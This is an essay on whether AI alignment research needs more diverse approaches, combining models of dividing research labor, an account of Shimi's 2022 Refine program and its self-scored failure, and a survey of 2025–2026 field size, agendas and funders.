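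A simulation gives some reason to think that a community can promote variety without sacrificing much. Currie and Avin (2019), in *Method Pluralism, Method Mismatch, & Method Bias*, modeled two kinds of researcher. Some look for the single most incisive piece of evidence, and others look for evidence from unrelated sources. By varying the standards for publication, they found that standards could keep both kinds in the community even where the available evidence heavily favored one, and that under some conditions the mixture raised the community's total output. Making publication easier for the disadvantaged kind worked better than making it harder for the other. However, both kinds of researcher in the model are competent, so the result doesn't address the worry about bad approaches.

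Another commenter objected that the problem may have no solution. Mathematicians looked for a general formula that solves fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots, until others proved that none exists. If everyone in a field assumes that success is possible, nobody looks for such a proof, and the commenter wanted "at least a few oddballs" to try. The commenter later reported that Shimi was very open to impossibility arguments and had sent a classic paper on such proofs in distributed computing. The objection therefore supports adding an approach, but it counts against the call for more people, since a proof of impossibility would mean that most of them should be doing something else.

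### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show when a field should divide its researchers among approaches. Suppose approach A has a 0.6 chance of being workable and approach B, independently, has a 0.3 chance. If an approach is workable, each person on it has an independent one-in-five chance of finding the solution, so the chance that at least one of n people finds it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

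Ten people on A succeed with probability 0.536. Moving two of them to B raises the chance to 0.553, the highest any split gives, while an even split lowers it to 0.524. With only three people, the chance is 0.293 if all work on A and falls to 0.263 if one moves to B. Splitting starts to help at seven people, when the last person on A would add more by working on B, even though B is the worse approach. The benefit is larger with twenty people, who succeed with probability 0.670 if thirteen work on A and seven on B, compared with 0.593 if all work on A.

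The benefit also depends on whether B can work where A fails.

| How A and B are related | All ten on A | Eight on A, two on B | Five on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.536 | 0.553 | 0.524 |
| B works only where A does (in half of those cases) | 0.536 | 0.517 | 0.469 |
| At most one of them works | 0.536 | 0.607 | 0.605 |

If B can work only where A does, moving anyone to B is a waste. It is hard to know in advance which row describes two real approaches, but Currie and Avin's account of independent evidence is a useful guide. They hold that two lines of evidence are independent to the extent that they rely on different background theories. Climate scientists can estimate past temperatures from boreholes and from fossil pollen, and a mistake about heat from the Earth's core would spoil only the borehole estimate. Two alignment agendas with different names may still fail together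 if, for example, both wrongly assume that an AI's abilities will grow gradually.

In all these cases, either A or B could solve the problem alone, but Shimi expects someone to assemble a solution from parts. If a solution needs a piece from A and a piece from B, ten people all working on A have no chance of success. Their best option is to split evenly, which gives them a 0.081 chance. Even a small field then needs to spread out. Shimi's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that solutions come from combining partial ideas, because diminishing returns alone justify only a modest amount of diversity.

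### Kitcher on dividing the work

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher studies the general form of this example. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography has the better odds, so each chemist rationally chooses it. The community never finds the structure, because only model-building would have revealed it.

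Kitcher writes the chance that n people succeed with a method as p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labor, and k measures how quickly effort pays off. He assumes for simplicity that at most one method works. If N people are available, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If this number is N or more, everyone should use the better method. Splitting is therefore worthwhile when there are many people, when the chance of success rises quickly with effort, or when the two methods have similar prospects. In the example above, k is about 0.22, and the formula gives 6.6 people out of ten. The best split in whole numbers is seven people on the better method and three on the other, with a 0.621 chance of success.

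The case for dividing researchers among methods weakens if a method needs a critical mass of people before it yields much. Kitcher shows that if one method could absorb the whole workforce before reaching its full potential, everyone should work on the better method. This complicates Shimi's argument, because he wanted many new approaches in a field where he thought conceptual researchers were scarce. With one person per approach, every approach might stay below critical mass.

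Kitcher's best-known suggestion is that selfish motives can help. Suppose the researchers want a prize, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With ten people on A, each has about a 5.4 percent chance. The first to switch to B would have a 6 percent chance, so someone switches. A second person would gain nothing by following, so nine people stay on A and one works on B. The community's chance of success is then 0.579, about halfway between 0.536, its chance with everyone on A, and the best possible 0.621. Kitcher concedes that it is an idealization to assume scientists know these probabilities. Michael Weisberg, on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions and got qualitatively different behavior.

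### Zollman on settling too early

Kitcher's chemists know the odds from the start, whereas Kevin Zollman modeled researchers who have to learn them from each other. His models belong to network epistemology, which Zollman (2025) describes as the study of how the structure of social networks affects the way people acquire, pass on and abandon beliefs.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) explains the set-up with doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time, but not that the new one is slightly better, with a success rate of 0.501. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and prescribes the drug they currently prefer to a batch of patients. They then update their opinion by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If every doctor comes to prefer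 the old drug, nobody collects more data on the new one, and the mistake becomes permanent.

Zollman found that communities with more connections agreed sooner but were more often wrong. When everyone sees everyone's results, one run of bad luck with the new drug can lead the whole community to abandon it. When doctors hear from only a few colleagues, some of them usually keep trying it long enough to show that it is better. In 2010 he showed that stubbornness can have the same effect, because doctors who start with more extreme opinions change their minds more slowly. Transient diversity, a period of disagreement before the community settles, helps in both cases.

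Rosenstock and colleagues then tested how much this result depends on the model's settings. They compared a ring, in which each researcher hears from two neighbors, with a network in which everyone hears from everyone. They varied the new option's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the batch from 1 to 6,000 trials and the community from 4 to 100 members, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. The ring did better only in a small range of settings where learning is especially difficult, with few researchers, small batches and almost no difference between the options, and outside that range it just slowed the researchers down.

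Conceptual alignment research in 2022 arguably belonged in the difficult region, since it had few people and little data. But unlike the doctors in Zollman's model, who see whether their patients recover, the researchers had no AI of the kind they feared to test their ideas on. Even without results to share, they could settle on an approach too early by deferring to whoever argued best or had the most prestige, but the model does not cover this kind of deference. Zollman's doctors also have the better drug available from the beginning, so the model gives a reason to keep existing approaches alive, which Leventov would also accept, but not to invent new ones.

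Weisberg and Muldoon came closer to Shimi's question with their "epistemic landscape", in which each point is a possible research approach with its own value, which scientists discover by exploring. The landscape resembles the space of evidence in "Levels of Pluralism". In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argued that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best strategy. They also identified errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's work and concluded that it had not shown that dividing up the search helps scientists gain knowledge.

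## Refine and what it shows about diversifying a field

By July 2022 Shimi had an explanation for why so few newcomers to conceptual alignment research tried new approaches. Nearly all of them learned the field from an established researcher, and along with useful knowledge they picked up their mentor's assumptions about what the problem consists of (Shimi calls these "ontological commitments"). Those assumptions made very different approaches hard to explore. Other potential researchers held back because they believed, wrongly in Shimi's view, that they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. People who did start alone got almost no feedback, because they usually knew nobody to ask and the Alignment Forum offered little even to established researchers.

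Groupthink is agreement that lasts because a group's members hold back their doubts, wanting to agree with one another. Agreement alone is not a sign of it. If ten researchers examine the same evidence separately and reach the same view, their agreement is justified and is some evidence that they are right. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the researchers would still agree if they had worked separately.

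Mentoring is the only one of Shimi's causes that resembles groupthink. Researchers who trained under the same few people would probably agree less if they had trained separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But this can happen without anyone suppressing doubts, because the alternatives never come up. The supposed entry requirements change who is in the field, and the lack of feedback mostly makes people working alone give up or join an existing group. Alignment researchers were also already willing to disagree, and Shimi himself mentions the field's "base negativity". Encouraging dissent would therefore have done little. Shimi needed different recruits and a different way to train them, and he set up Refine to provide both.

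### How the program worked

Refine ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then at Conjecture's London offices. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small early-stage charitable grants, paid for it. Shimi took the idea from startup incubators like Y Combinator. The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. They received a stipend, travel and housing, and did not have to work on Conjecture's research. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own and one was fairly new to it.

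The plan was for participants to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and the epistemology of alignment, and ten weeks generating and criticizing ideas. A participant would develop an idea and then discuss with Shimi its assumptions, where it failed, and which part might be a productive mistake. If they saw a way to improve the idea, the participant would work on the questions that had come up, and otherwise would write it up and start on another.

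Shimi was the only mentor. He described the role as that of a generalist who can see value and faults in almost any approach and does not supervise students in a specialty of his own. Participants in SERI MATS, the mentoring program that Leventov later wrote to, instead learned by working on a mentor's existing agenda. Shimi therefore called its model an "accelerated PhD".

A generalist has ontological commitments too, though. Shimi taught all five participants his own abstraction, unbounded atomic optimization, which presumes that the problem is hard. Everyone at Refine therefore absorbed one mentor's assumptions, while a MATS cohort absorbs those of several. The program may have moved people away from the established agendas while making them more like each other. Steven Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth agreed to provide an outside check by looking at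 some of the research and saying whether it excited them. They could judge its quality well, but they were established researchers with the kind of commitments that Refine was supposed to avoid.

### Zero out of five

Shimi wanted Refine to produce conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In Conjecture's retrospective, which he wrote a few weeks after the cohort finished, he reports where the five had got to:

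- Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches.
- One was still working out an idea.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means helping the field grow.
- One wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

Judged by the target alone, he scored this 0 out of 5 and said that the pilot had failed.

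Shimi was happy with much of the rest. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, became more productive and met many researchers. Several alignment researchers told him that participants understood the problem deeply by the end. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend the program and had got more out of it than they would have from their default plans. This is weaker evidence than the score, because some participants had already worked in alignment, Shimi also received negative feedback, and the participants had reason to be kind to someone who had just mentored them for three months.

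Shimi thought he had failed at every stage to optimize for the target. He had advertised on the websites, Slacks and Discords of effective altruists and rationalists, and so drew similar people. He wrote that there was "no way" he would have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist. In selecting among the applicants, he should have pushed harder for people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could handle the strain of independent research, had ideas of their own and could change their minds. Every participant needed to improve in at least one of these respects. The program had consisted mostly of discussing his abstraction and epistemological vigilance and commenting on ideas. He now thought it should have begun with explicit exercises, a concerted effort to find flaws in models of alignment, and a tour of the state of the art.

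The tour is in some tension with his account of why newcomers conform. He had told applicants that familiarity with alignment concepts could constrain their ideas, but after three months with five of them he wanted to teach more of the existing work and teach it earlier. He may have been right both times if a quick survey of many agendas entrenches a newcomer's assumptions less than a long apprenticeship in one, but Refine did not test that.

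He also came to doubt the goal of creating new researchers, because it leaves the hardest question, what concretely needs doing, to the next generation. He thought that might be right if there were plenty of time, or for someone with no ideas, but he had a plan of his own. He also thought almost every field-builder he knew was better than he was at training researchers, and he was content to leave it to MATS and similar programs. In the comments he said MATS would probably not reach very different kinds of people, though PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, might. He did not withdraw his claim that alignment needs more approaches, but he no longer thought training people to invent them was the best use of his time.

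### What a cohort of five can show

A fairly good program could have no successes in five attempts. If each participant independently had a one-in-five chance of starting a radically new agenda, all five would fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even with a 45 percent chance each, about one cohort in twenty would produce no such agenda. One success in five would have been excellent, given that Shimi named only five people as examples of the kind of researcher he wanted.

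Refine also had no comparison group, so nobody knows what the five participants would have done with the same money and no program. When a commenter asked for figures from MATS and similar programs, Shimi knew of none. The score also came from one judge, a few weeks after the three-month program ended. Shimi had told Ngo that crucial steps often look unpromising at the time, which is a good reason not to grade a research agenda that early.

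The evidence that Shimi's advertising drew too narrow a range of applicants is stronger, because he could see who had applied. He adds that even PIBBSS, which assembled a more varied group, had trouble with the social sciences. The Refine cohort also shows that removing specialist mentors does not guarantee a radical agenda within three months.

### Conjecture narrows its research

Conjecture had planned to try other ways of producing varied research if Refine failed, but it narrowed its own research instead. For most of 2022 it worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), conceptual alignment and epistemology. By 2023 it had turned to a single agenda, Cognitive Emulation, which aims to build AI systems that have bounded abilities and reason the way people do. Many of its interpretability researchers left, and Shimi moved on to other projects.

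This need not count against pluralism. De Langhe's defense of single-minded researchers in a diverse field also applies to companies, and a company of about twenty people may get further by concentrating on one approach. Conjecture's secrecy fits less well with Shimi's case. To keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, the company separated its projects so strictly that staff could be unaware some existed, and it withheld details of Cognitive Emulation from outsiders. Shimi hoped people would combine partial ideas, which they cannot do with ideas they have not heard of.

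### The field in 2025 and 2026

The field has grown a great deal since Refine. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the technical workforce at about 600 full-time equivalents, compared with an estimate of about 300 in 2022, and counts another 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. It counts 122 people at the organizations it classifies under interpretability. It counts eight under agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals and agency are, after a group of ten at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed in 2024. Byrnes is the only person listed under brain-like AI.

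These numbers are rough estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn and guesswork, with all 40 people at Anthropic listed under interpretability. But better counting would hardly reverse a difference of 122 to eight. When only one or two people work on an agenda, slow progress is weak evidence about whether the idea is any good.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by Arb Research, sorts a year's papers and posts into research agendas. Excluding its separate lists for AI companies, it has 74 agendas with about 770 outputs, some listed more than once.

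| Area | Agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models' behavior from outside | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Groups of AIs, institutions and societies | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

One evaluation agenda, in which researchers attack current models to see how the models behave, has 57 outputs, nearly as many as all nine theoretical agendas combined. The compilers admit they mostly capture work that is easy to write up, so there is probably more theoretical work than they counted.

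The total of seventy-four agendas is an imperfect measure of pluralism because it depends on how finely one divides the work. The compilers group work by similar methods, similar aims or shared leaders. Nearly all the interpretability agendas, for example, examine the insides of trained neural networks. In Shimi's terms, they are mostly different approaches within one operationalization, so they may share its blind spots. The survey's companion website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), also sorts agendas by the problem they could help with. It links 24 to specifying human values but only six to corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction or shutdown.

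### Whether the field has gathered in the wrong place

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". He had hoped that the field would acquire a paradigm and speed up. He says that some paradigm did form, but around problems that are easy to work on, most of which are not plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He imagines a researcher who looks at a hard problem, sees no way to begin, and turns back to easier ones within seconds. He mostly assumes that this account of the field is right and does not try to convince people who doubt it.

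Gietelink Oldenziel, from the Refine cohort, shares much of Wentworth's taste in research but disagrees with him about mainstream work. He helped organize ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment that Wentworth had praised, and he believes theory is neglected and possibly crucial. But he called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly. He thinks demonstrations of alarming AI behavior probably influence policy more than a long conceptual essay does, and that experiments on neural networks will be key to any grounded theory of them. He also sees many possible worlds in which theory comes too late or cannot succeed, while more ordinary methods work.

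Someone who replied to him asked where an additional researcher would add the most, and granted that mainstream research is valuable but argued that theory is now far more neglected. This is a better argument for diversity than Wentworth's because it doesn't require anyone to believe that most of the field is wasting its time. But it works only if theory has a reasonable chance of helping. One early contributor to agent foundations doubts that the subject has much connection to the AI now in development, and calls it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

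Researchers in the mainstream accept part of Wentworth's complaint. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ngo, who had debated Shimi in 2022, grants that the people who expected advanced AI to come from existing methods were right. But he treats the research strategy that went with that prediction as a separate matter. Even if developers build dangerous AI out of today's kind of neural network, experiments on today's networks may be a poor way to learn how to make it safe.

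Some of the convergence is surely justified. Researchers now have capable models to experiment on, which they lacked in 2022, and many would have turned to that evidence without pressure from colleagues. The small number of people still working on other approaches is harder to defend, and funding may be part of the reason for it.

### Money and new entrants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders and uses a somewhat broader count. By its figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72 percent of the listed money in 2025 and will provide about 54 percent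 in 2026. The entries overlap a little, and the drop depends partly on $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November.

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that a funder as dominant as Coefficient Giving passes its blind spots on to the field. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" If organizations drop ideas for that reason, it is closer to groupthink than anything on Shimi's list. Lewars advises donors and manages a fund, so he has a stake in this, but he also gives two arguments against his view. New foundations may hire people with the same opinions, and having more independent funders makes it more likely that one of them will back something harmful.

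Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it wants other funders to join it. It has also made it easier for a single employee to back an unusual project, since a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Fewer people can now block a grant, but the tastes of a few people also carry great weight. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year.

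The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Refine, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Anyone planning a second Refine could apply to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which also makes early-stage grants, or to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that had made 1,276 grants worth about $9 million in total by November 2026.

Large funders are also paying for new directions. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million to help the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind looks for people to found more organizations. In Britain, *The Alignment Project* (2025) offers grants of up to £1 million, sometimes more, and seeks contributions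 from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory.

The basic design of the training programs has changed less. MATS still works through mentors, and one of its streams, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, now places fellows with the largest funder's technical team. A newcomer there may learn the funder's assumptions along with the mentor's. PIBBSS and Iliad, the organization behind the ILIAD conference, offered *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, a six-week program in which mathematicians and physicists develop a research proposal with established mentors. Iliad has since expanded this into a taught course and a three-month fellowship.

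These programs bring in people from outside machine learning. But Iliad's *Announcing*, its notice of the fall 2026 programs, says the organizers will select applicants by "estimated mathematical strength". That is reasonable for a fellowship in applied mathematics, but it leaves out most of the linguists and sociologists whom Refine also failed to reach.
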